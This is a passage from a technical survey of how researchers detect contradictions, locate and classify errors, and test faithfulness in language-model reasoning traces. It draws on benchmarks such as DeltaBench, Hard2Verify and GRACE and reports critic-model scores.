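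False alarms are easier to measure when researchers plant the contradictions themselves. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) did this with tax problems, putting the contradictions in the input instead of the trace. When models had to verify the input, they flagged 77% of the contradictory cases and 2.5% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 inputs were contradictory, there would be about 39 correct flags and 24 false ones. If only 10 were contradictory, about three flags in four would be false.

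Comparing repeated answers worked much worse. Flagging a problem whenever three attempts disagreed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions and falsely flagged 3% to 14% of the clean inputs. A model that overlooks a contradiction may resolve it the same way each time, so agreement between attempts is weak evidence that the input is consistent.

Models can also fail to notice a contradiction while solving a problem. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave 16 open-weight models chains of premises with a contradiction placed before or after the chain. Most of the failures were ordinary wrong answers, and token limits did not explain them.

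Finding the source of a contradiction is harder still. For some questions in the harder HyperLogic set, models must find a group of rules that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is removed. Models answered only 15.3% of these correctly, even when they could write and run code.

### Incompatible answers to related questions

In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) asked models roughly five related questions about each set of facts and rules. For each question, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A solver then checked whether the answers, taken together, were consistent with the rules.

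With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, but only 60% of its sets of answers were consistent. A majority vote over 20 attempts at each question raised these figures only to 86% and 63%. Voting on each question separately does not ensure that the winning answers are consistent with each other.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model with 84% accuracy and independent errors would get all five or so answers right in about 41% of the sets, so nearly a third of the consistent sets would contain at least one wrong answer. A model that always answered "unknown" would also never contradict itself, because that answer doesn't commit it to any claim.

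These figures are approximate. Another table in the same paper lists DeepSeek-R1's baseline as 68% accuracy and 62% consistency, while the main results without written reasoning are 80% and 56%. The method relies on a language model to turn answers into logic, and annotators judged about 93% of these translations correct. If translation errors were independent, about three sets in ten would contain at least one. Salla and colleagues report that the failures they found made the system treat the answer as unknown, which hides contradictions instead of creating false ones. They also acknowledge that translation errors can skew the solver's result in either direction.

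Reversing a comparison avoids the translation step. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether one book is longer than another, then swapped the two books. If the lengths differ, the answer to exactly one of the two questions is yes. They built 4,834 such pairs and had each model answer every question ten times, writing out its reasoning first.

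They flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points. And the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that leaning.

| Model | Pairs flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.57–14.47% |
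| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 6.68–8.16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 5.85–7.24% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 3.92–5.09% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% | 2.76–3.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.76–2.60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 1.70–2.49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 1.47–2.23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 0.92–1.55% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 0.31–0.70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 0.29–0.65% |
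| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% | 0.12–0.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0.06–0.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% | 0.00–0.10% |

The table measures systematic bias, not how often a model's answers to a pair of questions contradict each other. A model that answered both questions at random would give the same answer to both half the time, but the test would rarely flag it because the model's accuracy would be about equal on the two questions.

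In one flagged pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the published trace it compared the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. In about half of the flagged pairs, the typical model changed only the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates. The two traces then contradict each other, although each may be consistent on its own.

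The lowest rates are hard to interpret because some of the question pairs are ambiguous. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of the pairs by hand and judged about 2% to be ambiguous, with an interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. Nine of the 16 rates in the table are below 2%, so ambiguity could account for much of those rates. When the researchers allowed "N/A" as an answer, ChatGPT-4o's rate fell from 0.49% to 0.06%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 13.49% to 12.81%. The larger rates therefore seem to reflect a real bias.

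Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-perfect score is also partly due to caution. With the smaller reasoning budget, it declined to give a clear answer at least once on 27% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the larger budget. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Salla and colleagues' newer results use harder questions and a different measure, so they do not show whether reversed comparisons have become more or less of a problem.

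### Contradictions that do no harm

A correct argument may contain statements that cannot all be true. In a proof by contradiction, the writer assumes something, derives an impossible result and concludes that the assumption is false. In the seating puzzle, suppose Cara is in chair 1. Ben must sit to her left, but there is no chair there, so Cara is not in chair 1. This argument contains both "Cara is in chair 1" and its negation, but the first is only an assumption.

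The full solution to the puzzle also considers Ana in chair 1 and then Ana in chair 3, which cannot both be true. A detector that ignored the words "suppose" and "case" would flag this correct solution and pass the earlier trace that missed a case. To avoid this, the detector must record which assumptions each statement depends on and compare only statements that the model asserts together. Models also sometimes lose track of which assumptions apply, as when they carry original facts into a hypothetical question in HyperLogic.

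An abandoned attempt is harmless if the model withdraws the false statement and no longer relies on it. For example, a model may place Ana in chair 1, then correct this to chair 3. The resulting contradiction in the trace matters only if a later step still uses chair 1. Salimi and colleagues therefore count only unresolved contradictions.

VeriCoT could reject such a correction because, as Feng and colleagues describe it, it adds accepted steps to a set of established statements and never removes them. If "Ana is in chair 1" entered the set first, the solver would mark the correction as a contradiction and keep the false statement. This matters less for the short explanations Feng and colleagues tested than for the long traces of reasoning models, which often try an idea and then abandon it.

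## How errors in a trace are located and classified

A false statement is an error even if the model later withdraws it, but researchers must decide whether to count it. They must also decide where each step ends and which category each error belongs in. These decisions can change the published percentages even when the traces stay the same.

### Labelling a short trace

A model is given the letters P, F, W, C, N, H in that order. It must start at the second letter, move forward three places, back one and forward two, then name the letter it reaches. The correct stops are N, C and H. The invented trace below contains two separate errors.

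| Line of the trace | True position | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start at letter 2, F. | 2, F | Correct |
| 2. Forward three: F, W, C. Now at letter 4, C. | 5, N | First wrong step |
| 3. Back one: letter 3, W. | 4, C | Correct move from a wrong position |
| 4. Wait, F doesn't count as a move. 2 + 3 = 5, which is N, and back one is letter 4, C. | 4, C | Correct, and repairs line 2 |
| 5. Forward two: 4 + 2 = 6, which is N. | 6, H | New error: right position, wrong letter |
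| 6. Answer: N. | H | Repeats the error in line 5 |

A checker can label this trace in five stages:

1. Split the trace into steps. Splitting by line gives six, but line 4 redoes the first move and then makes the second, so the lines do not match the moves one to one.
2. Work out the true position and letter for each step.
3. Mark the first wrong step, which is line 2.
4. Decide whether the model repaired the error. It did so in line 4, and no later line uses the wrong position.
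5. Give each error a type. Line 2 contains an off-by-one update error, because the model counted F as the first of the three places. Line 5 contains a reading error.

The fourth stage matters most for explaining the wrong answer. Correcting line 5 would make the answer right, but correcting line 2 would not help because the model had already recovered from that error. A study that recorded only the first wrong step would incorrectly identify line 2 as the cause of the failure.

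### Splitting traces and marking wrong steps

Reasoning models write long continuous traces, which researchers usually split into steps at blank lines. This can cut a derivation or a piece of code in half, so *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) splits at a blank line only if the text before it ends a sentence. It does not use a language model to split the text, because the model's divisions vary between runs and it may alter the wording. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, avoided the need to split traces by having the model write one step at a time and stopping it at each line break.

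The rule for splitting a trace into steps affects the error rate. Wang and colleagues applied their rule to 1,920 solutions by Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model, to problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. The rule produced 295,453 steps, or about 154 per trace, and a panel of critic models flagged 2.9% of the steps. If a different rule cut every step in two and each error fell in only one half, the rate would halve without any change in the model's reasoning.

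Judging 154 steps one by one is also hard for people. He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the DeltaBench benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* The benchmark groups the steps of each trace into sections, each covering one subtask. Its 1,236 traces average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections. Because a wrong section can also contain correct steps, annotators record where its first error occurs, why it is an error and how to correct it.

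Studies also differ in how many steps they mark. Tyen and colleagues' annotators stopped at the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether to call a later step wrong if it follows correctly from an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues told their critic models to mark every step that rests on an earlier error. The letter trace contains two separate errors, but the first rule gives one wrong line and the second gives four.

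Repairs are even harder to score. In DeltaBench, annotators marked where a model reflected on its earlier work, and about 68% of these reflections counted as useless. DeltaBench counts a reflection as effective only if it leads to the right answer, so the correction in line 4 of the letter trace would be useless because the model went on to misread the last letter. Some of the reflections counted as useless may therefore have repaired individual errors.

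### Four ways to find an error

The table compares four methods on the letter trace, assuming that each works as intended.

| Method | What it needs | Lines it flags | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the steps in a simulator | One correct state per step, in a format a program can read | 2, 3, 5, 6 | Why the state is wrong |
| Checking equations or logic | Statements that a program can translate | None, because both equations are true | Misread inputs and wrong plans |
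| Human annotation up to the first error | Time, clear rules and sometimes expertise | 2 | Later errors, including line 5 |
| A critic model told to include later effects | The problem, the trace and a prompt | 2, 3, 5, 6 | Errors it overlooks, with false alarms as well |

Simulators located the exact position of the first error in the swap task and in Tower of Hanoi, which an overlap score such as the State-Space Jaccard measure cannot do. Tyen and colleagues used a similar check on a bracket-matching task, in which a model must supply the brackets that close a sequence. Their program generated the expected steps and compared the model's symbols with them.

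The program found errors in 650 of 986 bracket traces, although only 504 had wrong answers. At least 146 of the 482 traces with correct answers therefore contained an error. The traces followed a predictable format, but the program still needed special rules for small variations, such as symbols in quotation marks or two final steps merged into one. If a reasoning model backtracks, as in line 4 of the letter trace, its trace would be much harder to match to a list of expected states.

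### Failures without a false equation

Equations are easier to check than other free text, because a program can test each one without knowing the answer to the problem. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) used a parser to extract equations from the traces of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023, and the algebra program sympy to test them. The traces came from the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Only 32.9% of the failed traces contained a false equation that this method could locate.

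In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so the correct income is $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, so the equation check passes the whole trace. A human reader would mark the first equation as the first wrong step, because the problem gives no reason to multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten.

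Hegde added other signals, such as whether the trace used the numbers in the question, and trained a classifier on them. Given one wrong trace and one correct trace, the classifier rated the wrong one as more suspicious about 74% of the time. It flagged only 12% of the traces that carried out a wrong plan correctly, a lower rate than its 18% for correct traces.

In a further test, Hegde looked for wrong plans by turning each trace into a small program. Hegde then changed one number in the question and compared the program's answer for the new number with the model's answer to the changed question. When the two matched, the original trace was correct 61% of the time, compared with 32% for all the traces tested. A mismatch was weaker evidence of an error, since it also occurred for 46% of the correct traces, and neither result shows which step is wrong.

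The 32.9% figure may not apply to current reasoning models, since LLaMA-2-7B-chat solved only 28% of the test problems. A stronger model might make fewer arithmetic errors, leaving even fewer false equations to find, or it might make fewer planning errors. Hegde's parser also cannot distinguish equations the model keeps from ones it withdraws, which matters more for reasoning models than in short solutions. It would count "12 × 4 = 46" as an error even if the model immediately corrected it to 48.

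Translating whole statements into logic, as VeriCoT does, covers more than equations, but a faulty translation can make a sound step fail.

### Human annotators

People agree closely when they check short traces against clear rules. Tyen and colleagues had at least three annotators check each of 1,200 traces for word sorting, object tracking, logical deduction and arithmetic. The traces averaged 5 to 12 steps, depending on the task, and checking them required no expertise. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was at least 0.979 on every task.

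In one sorting trace, the model dropped the word "hypochlorite" from an intermediate list but included it in the final answer, which was correct. The annotators marked the shorter list as the first wrong step. In logical deduction, at least 39 of the 45 traces with correct answers contained a marked mistake. At least 17 arithmetic traces had wrong answers but no marked mistake. Researchers therefore can't substitute the final answer for labels on the steps.

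Long traces take far more work to annotate. He et al. recruited annotators with master's degrees and doctorates, assigned three to each trace, and added two reviewers and spot checks. This cost about $15 per trace on average, or roughly $18,500 for the whole benchmark.

Annotators find it easier to agree on whether a step is wrong than on the type of error. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, tested whether the passages given to the model supported each step in a trace. They call a supported step faithful, but such a step may not reflect the computation behind the answer. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 on whether a step had support and 0.75 on the type of error. The researchers chose traces on which three judge models disagreed, so agreement might be higher on ordinary traces.

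### How accurate critic models are

Critic models can read any trace without a simulator or a parser, but early ones often failed to find the mistake. Across Tyen and colleagues' five tasks, GPT-4 did best when it judged one step at a time with a yes or no, and it then correctly located the first mistake, or reported that there was none, in 52.9% of traces. When it reasoned about each step before judging it, its accuracy rose from 65% to 91% on object tracking but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction.

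Checking one step at a time gives a critic more chances to raise a false alarm. If it has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independently of the others, it will pass 89% of error-free traces with 12 steps but only 21% of those with 154. Tyen and colleagues found that the methods that required more output caught more mistakes but also wrongly flagged more error-free traces.

Later benchmarks score every step or section, using three rates. Precision (P) is the share of flagged steps that are wrong. Recall (R) is the share of wrong steps that the critic flags. Specificity (S) is the share of correct steps that it leaves alone. Two common scores combine them:

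F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

balanced F1 = 2RS / (R + S)

| Benchmark | Critic model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| DeltaBench | GPT-4 Turbo | F1, averaged over traces | 40.8 |
| DeltaBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | F1, averaged over traces | 43.4 |
| DeltaBench | GPT-5.4 | F1, averaged over traces | 47.2 |
| Hard2Verify (competition mathematics) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Balanced F1 | 73.7 |
| Hard2Verify (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.4 | Balanced F1 | 83.9 |
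| GRACE | GPT-5.4 | F1 | 78.5 |
| GRACE | Gemini 3.1 Pro | F1 | 81.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo was the best critic in the original DeltaBench study, locating the first error in 57% of traces. Models trained to reason had no advantage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4, and its score was 36% lower on its own traces than on other models' traces. Critics did worse on longer traces, although longer traces may also come from harder problems. They were generally best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a poor choice of strategy.

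The improvement from 40.8 to 47.2 is small for a year or more of progress, and some of it may come from Wang and colleagues' prompt, which was much more detailed than the original study's. Their critic models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026, so newer models may do better.

GPT-5.4's scores of 47.2 and 83.9 come from different measures as well as different traces. GPT-5.4 scored 61.8 on DeltaBench when Wang and colleagues applied balanced F1 to its results. With all traces pooled, only 17% of the sections it flagged were ones the annotators had marked as wrong or useless. Some of the other flagged sections may only build on an earlier error, since the critic's instructions were to include those. DeltaBench's own scoring ignores flags after the last section the annotators marked, so it penalises such flags less.

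Critics also differ in the errors they make. On Hard2Verify, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the wrong steps and GPT-5.4 found 83%. About four in five of the steps each model flagged were in fact wrong, so Opus scored lower mainly because it missed more errors.

Running a critic several times catches many of the errors that a single run misses. Three runs of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 67 to 69 on Hard2Verify. Counting every step that any run flagged raised the score to 80.2, and having the three copies discuss their findings raised it to 82.3. A majority vote scored only 67.4, because the runs rarely flagged exactly the same steps. The discussion cost $12.35 for 200 solutions, compared with $79.13 for a single pass by Opus.

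A panel of four other models checked Nemotron's 1,920 competition solutions. It flagged 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right answers. These traces have no human labels, so it is unclear how many of the 505 contained a real but harmless flaw and how many were false alarms.

### Correcting an error after finding it

Tyen and colleagues concluded in 2023 that models were poor at finding mistakes but could correct them. When given the true location of the first mistake, the models corrected many wrong answers and rarely made right ones wrong, and results improved on all five tasks. A small classifier trained on other tasks located mistakes better than a prompted large model.

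Newer results suggest that models correct more errors when given a description of the error as well as its location. Wang and colleagues had Nemotron retry the 877 competition solutions that the panel had flagged. It got 71.2% right when given only the locations, and 76.2% when also given a diagnosis and a severity rating. Only 57.6% of the original solutions were right, but the experiment had no retry without feedback, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from simply trying again.

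Hegde found that retries could do nearly as much harm as good. The classifier flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 right. Retrying fixed 58 of the wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the right ones, a net gain of eight. In general, if a share π of N flagged answers is wrong, and retries fix a share F of the wrong answers and damage a share D of the right ones, then

change in right answers = N[πF − (1 − π)D]

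Retrying helps only if π, the share of the classifier's flags that are correct, is greater than D / (F + D), which here is 85.9%. The classifier's π was 87.6%, just above this threshold.

Hegde attributes the low repair rate to a lack of correct work to build on. Of the traces with a locatable false equation, 52% had it in the first step, so only about 16% of all failures had correct equations followed by a false one. The 16% probably understates how many traces began well, because a trace with no false equation can start with useful steps and go wrong later, when the model chooses the wrong operation.

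### Where error categories come from

Hegde defined eight error types in advance, with rules for assigning them from a trace's equations and the numbers in the question. Such rules give the same result every time, but they can only find errors that someone anticipated. In 8% of the failures, no rule applied with enough confidence. A classifier trained to predict the error type was right only 59% of the time on the test questions.

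He and colleagues instead derived their categories from the annotators' findings. Their list has eight groups and 23 types, including numerical errors, contradictions and missed boundary cases. The nine code-execution categories also came from people sorting their own notes on failures. This approach lets people recognise unexpected kinds of error, but another team might categorise the same errors differently.

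A language model can also create the categories. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a question, a wrong answer and, where available, a reference answer and other models' correct answers. It lists what a correct solution requires, finds the first major error and gives it a short label. The model then groups batches of labels into categories, revises the categories with each new batch and assigns every label to one of them. The method produced 17 categories from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets.

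Wang and colleagues applied a similar method to errors in competition mathematics and identified eight categories with 56 subcategories. They warn that another run could produce slightly different labels and counts, and they present the list as a demonstration rather than a standard.

Pham and colleagues had Qwen3.5 27B describe in its own words what was wrong with more than 30,000 steps. A clustering program grouped similar descriptions into 138 clusters, leaving 14% of the descriptions ungrouped, and the researchers merged the clusters by hand into eight categories. Four categories cover errors in using evidence from the passages, and the other four cover errors of inference. The inference errors had ended up in a single large cluster because the descriptions were too general, so the researchers had to run a second, more detailed analysis to separate them.

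They then tested how much the results depended on Qwen. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, critiqued the same steps, and a program matched each critique to the nearest existing cluster. The shares of evidence errors changed by at most three percentage points, and the shares of inference errors changed more.

| Inference error | Qwen3.5 27B as critic | Gemma 4 31B as critic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Breaks a stated rule | 27.4% | 26.2% |
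| Reverses a logical or causal relationship | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Claims more than the premises support | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| Misreads the argument | 21.7% | 25.7% |

Changing the critic, the model that analyses the traces, cut the reported share of reversed relationships by almost half. If two studies examined the same traces, one with Qwen as the critic and the other with Gemma, the difference in their results could be mistaken for an improvement in the logic of the model being studied.

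The categories were more stable than the shares. When the researchers repeated the whole process with Gemma, they arrived at the same eight categories. But people again did the final merging, and anyone who knew the original list may have tended to reproduce it.

Giving a critic the list of error categories can also affect which errors it finds. Gemma 4 31B scored 77.5 at detecting unsupported steps with the list in its prompt and 68.8 without it, so detection and classification are not fully separate measurements. Classification was harder than detection for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 81.5 at finding unsupported steps but 72.1 at naming their type.

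### One miscounted list in several schemes

Suppose 12 guests each pay $5. A model makes a numbered copy of the guest list but leaves out the eighth name. It writes that there are 11 guests and calculates 11 × 5 = 55, when the correct total is $60. The table shows where this error probably belongs under the published definitions, although an annotator might classify it differently.

| Scheme | Likely category | Reason |
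|---|---|---|
| Dai and Fan, failed counts | Counting its own copy | The model counted an inaccurate copy correctly |
| Abdollahi and colleagues, code execution | Computation | This category includes miscounted lengths |
| *HyperLogic* | Missed cases | Its counting category applies only if the model found the right cases |
| He and colleagues | Calculation error | The number of guests is wrong |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Counting or enumeration error | This category includes undercounts |
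| Wang and colleagues | Reasoning on an uncorrected false premise | The model goes on to use 11 |
| Pham and colleagues | Contradiction | The number conflicts with the list |
| Hegde | Misread question | The only equation is true |

One study could classify an omission as a counting error while another classifies the same omission as a computation error. The large share of computation errors in the code-execution study and the small share of counting errors in *HyperLogic* therefore do not show that models count better in logic puzzles than in code.

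Percentages can also differ depending on whether a study counts defects or steps. Wang and colleagues' panel found 3,384 defects in the Nemotron traces, and one defect could span several steps. With the same traces, critics and categories, output failures, such as unfinished or garbled text, ranked fifth of the eight categories by number of defects but among the top two by number of flagged steps.

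A fair comparison between two models needs the same critic, category list, splitting rule and unit of counting. Even then, each error type's share of the total does not show which model makes more errors. If a model halves all its errors except miscounts, the share of miscounts will rise although the model counts no worse. The number of errors of each type per 100 problems would be a clearer measure.

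### Traces cut off by a token limit

A trace that reaches its token limit may contain no error at all. If the scoring program takes the last number in the unfinished text as the answer, it can count an intermediate result as a wrong answer. Rathva (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, attributes 8 of 11 errors to such cut-offs. The test used 15 competition problems, three open-weight models and a limit of 4,096 tokens. On one problem, two of the models ran out of tokens one step before the answer.

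The software that runs a model usually reports whether the model stopped on its own or reached its length limit. In Rathva's test, 11 of the 12 traces that ended normally had correct answers. The study is very small, and its figures do not fully agree, since it also describes a problem on which all three models finished reasoning and gave the same wrong answer. But the status takes no extra work to record and separates unfinished traces from finished ones more reliably than reading the text does.

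Raising the token limit can change the diagnosis. On one problem, whose correct answer was 797, QwQ-32B was cut off at 4,096 tokens, and the scoring program extracted 16,777,192 as its answer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the model finished, but the error was now a contradiction between trace and answer. The model correctly showed that 34 could not be right and then submitted 34.

Critic models may treat an unfinished trace as a serious reasoning error. Wang and colleagues' panel classified 254 defects (7.5%) as truncated or incomplete solutions. In one example, the model found a correct formula but stopped mid-sentence before applying it. The panel rated this defect "fatal", although the prompt reserved that rating for traces that teach a false general rule or fact. Hegde avoided this confusion by giving truncated traces their own category, which contained 5% of the failures.

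Excluding unfinished traces would create a different bias. In Dai and Fan's counting tests, many traces reached the limit because the model kept recounting the items, so the cut-off resulted from its difficulty with the task. Reporting these traces separately, and rerunning some with a higher limit, would show how many were close to an answer and how many were just repeating the count.

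## Whether a trace shows how the answer was reached

Even if every step in a trace is labelled correctly, the labels don't show whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. Dai and Fan could not derive 434 of the wrong counts from the visible reasoning, which suggests that models sometimes don't use the steps they write.

### Valid, supporting and causal traces

A trace is valid if every step is true of the problem or follows from earlier steps. It supports the answer if the answer follows from the steps, even if those steps are false. It caused the answer if a different trace would have led the model to a different answer.

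Each property can fail while the other two hold. In an invented problem, a shelf holds 3 red books and 4 blue ones, and someone borrows 2, so 5 are left. The last column shows what happens if a researcher changes the first sum to 9 and lets the model continue.

| Trace and answer | Valid | Supports the answer | Caused the answer | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 8, 8 − 2 = 6. Answer: 6 | No | Yes | Yes | The answer becomes 7 |
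| 3 + 4 = 7, 7 − 2 = 5. Answer: 7 | Yes | No | Yes | The answer becomes 9 |
| 3 + 4 = 7, 7 − 2 = 5. Answer: 5 | Yes | Yes | No | The answer stays 5 |

In the second row, the model copied its answer from the first sum instead of the last. In the third row, it would have answered 5 whatever the trace contained.

A faithful trace must both affect the answer and reflect the computation that produced it. Nobody can observe that whole computation in a large model, so each test of faithfulness checks only part of it.

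### Right answers with faulty arguments

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often a solution with the right answer contains a false step. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. The models wrote these 237 solutions for the reader, and their hidden reasoning was not included. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing the source of each label.

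The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 24 of those contained an error.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Exploratory, or repaired later | 8 | The model gives the rank of a matrix as one, then calculates the correct rank several steps later |
| Side claim | 7 | It misdescribes a wave's phase, but the question asks only for the amplitude |
| No effect on the conclusion | 7 | The same wrong factor enters twice and cancels out |
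| Breaks the supporting argument | 2 | It assumes that two values are equal, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85 |

In the last example, the model had to count the values below 14. Both are, so the count was right. The other broken argument concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. The model had to determine whether a resonance frequency goes up or down, and it answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude falls. The frequency does go down, but for a different reason.

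The three models answered 65% of the problems correctly. The figure falls to 64% without the two correct answers that rested on broken arguments, and to 55% if a solution must have no false step. Scoring by answers therefore gave a good estimate of how often the argument held up, but it is a poor way to find errors, because 24 of the 107 solutions with an error (22%) would pass. Yeadon and colleagues used only questions that are hard to answer by guessing, and lucky answers are probably more common on yes-or-no questions. The split of the 24 between broken arguments and other errors is approximate, since the lead author had to decide the label in 16 of them.

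*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports a larger mismatch, using a judge model to score the reasoning on puzzles that require finding a rule from examples. In 38% of 480 evaluations, a right answer came with flawed reasoning or a wrong answer came with sound understanding. That figure depends on the judge model's accuracy.

Right answers can also become weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get harder. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained small models on synthetic school mathematics, where a program can check every step against the problem. The training traces were all valid and covered up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of right answers had an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

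About half of the invalid traces on problems with 23 operations were well formed and had correct arithmetic, but nearly all of these used a wrong quantity in some step. For example, a step might add the number of manatees instead of the number of glands and still get the right sum because both numbers are 21. Such coincidences are more likely here than in ordinary arithmetic because the problems use only 23 different numbers.

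Giving critic models the correct answer helped them flag solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped them flag faulty solutions with right answers. Yeadon and colleagues had eight critics check the physics solutions with and without the correct answer. Having it raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points on average. On the 24 faulty solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell by 8 points, which could be chance.

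The researchers also told seven of the critics that wrong answers were correct, then had them check the solutions that gave those answers. The share of solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Answer keys can contain such mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed closely to be incorrect or physically defective. The critics located the first error most often, 42% of the time, when they judged a solution before seeing the answer.

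### Wrong answers after sound steps

In the opposite failure, the trace is correct but the model reports the wrong answer. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) studied this in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* using logical operators, which take two true-or-false values and return one. Some had familiar names such as AND, and others had invented names such as BLIF. Each problem defined the operator in a table and asked for the result of a chain of operations.

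On 450 chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last step gave "True", but the model answered "False". A program confirmed the same pattern in all 34 errors from a second set of 300 problems. The pattern also appeared in 17 of 19 errors on chains that mixed several operators.

Rao and colleagues then showed Claude each of its 31 traces in a new conversation and asked for the value computed in the last step. Claude gave the right value every time. A prompt that made the model look up each step in the table removed all the errors on the second set. The traces therefore contained enough information for a correct answer, and the model went wrong when it produced its answer.

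The cause is less clear. Claude did better on chains of eight operations than on chains of seven, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. Every error replaced "True" with "False", which suggests a bias towards "False". The standard prompt asked for only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote out its steps anyway, and this mismatch may have contributed. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3-mini made no errors at this length.

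Models can also make reporting errors on multiple-choice questions. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that a Llama model chose the wrong option in about 9% of its multiple-choice outputs, in some cases because it converted a unit or decimal incorrectly after a valid calculation. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) has a separate category for traces that have correct steps and a right answer but no complete path from the premises to the conclusion.

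### Editing and deleting steps

Researchers can test whether a trace caused an answer by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it explicitly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong.

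| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the errors more often on tasks they found harder. Changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 16.2% on counting objects and 64.5% on longer arithmetic problems, so the type of edit does not explain this pattern. A wrong number in a counting trace may therefore not be the reason for a wrong total.

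The 40.9% for hard reasoning is probably too high. Two people who checked a random sample attributed 24% of the hard-reasoning cases to the planted error, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. The order of the three tasks stayed the same. R1-Distill-Qwen is the only reasoning model in the table. Its low rates may not apply to its trace, because Jia and Mu edited the solution it writes after the trace.

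von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models directly. The edits included false facts, wrong steps, random characters and unrelated text, at five points in each trace. After most edits, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight continuations. Early edits did more damage, as they also did in Jia and Mu's test. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, which probably made recovery easier.

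Paraphrasing a trace lowered accuracy even though the meaning stayed the same. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait", which often precede a correction. The wording of a trace can therefore affect the answer in ways that a summary of its content would not show.

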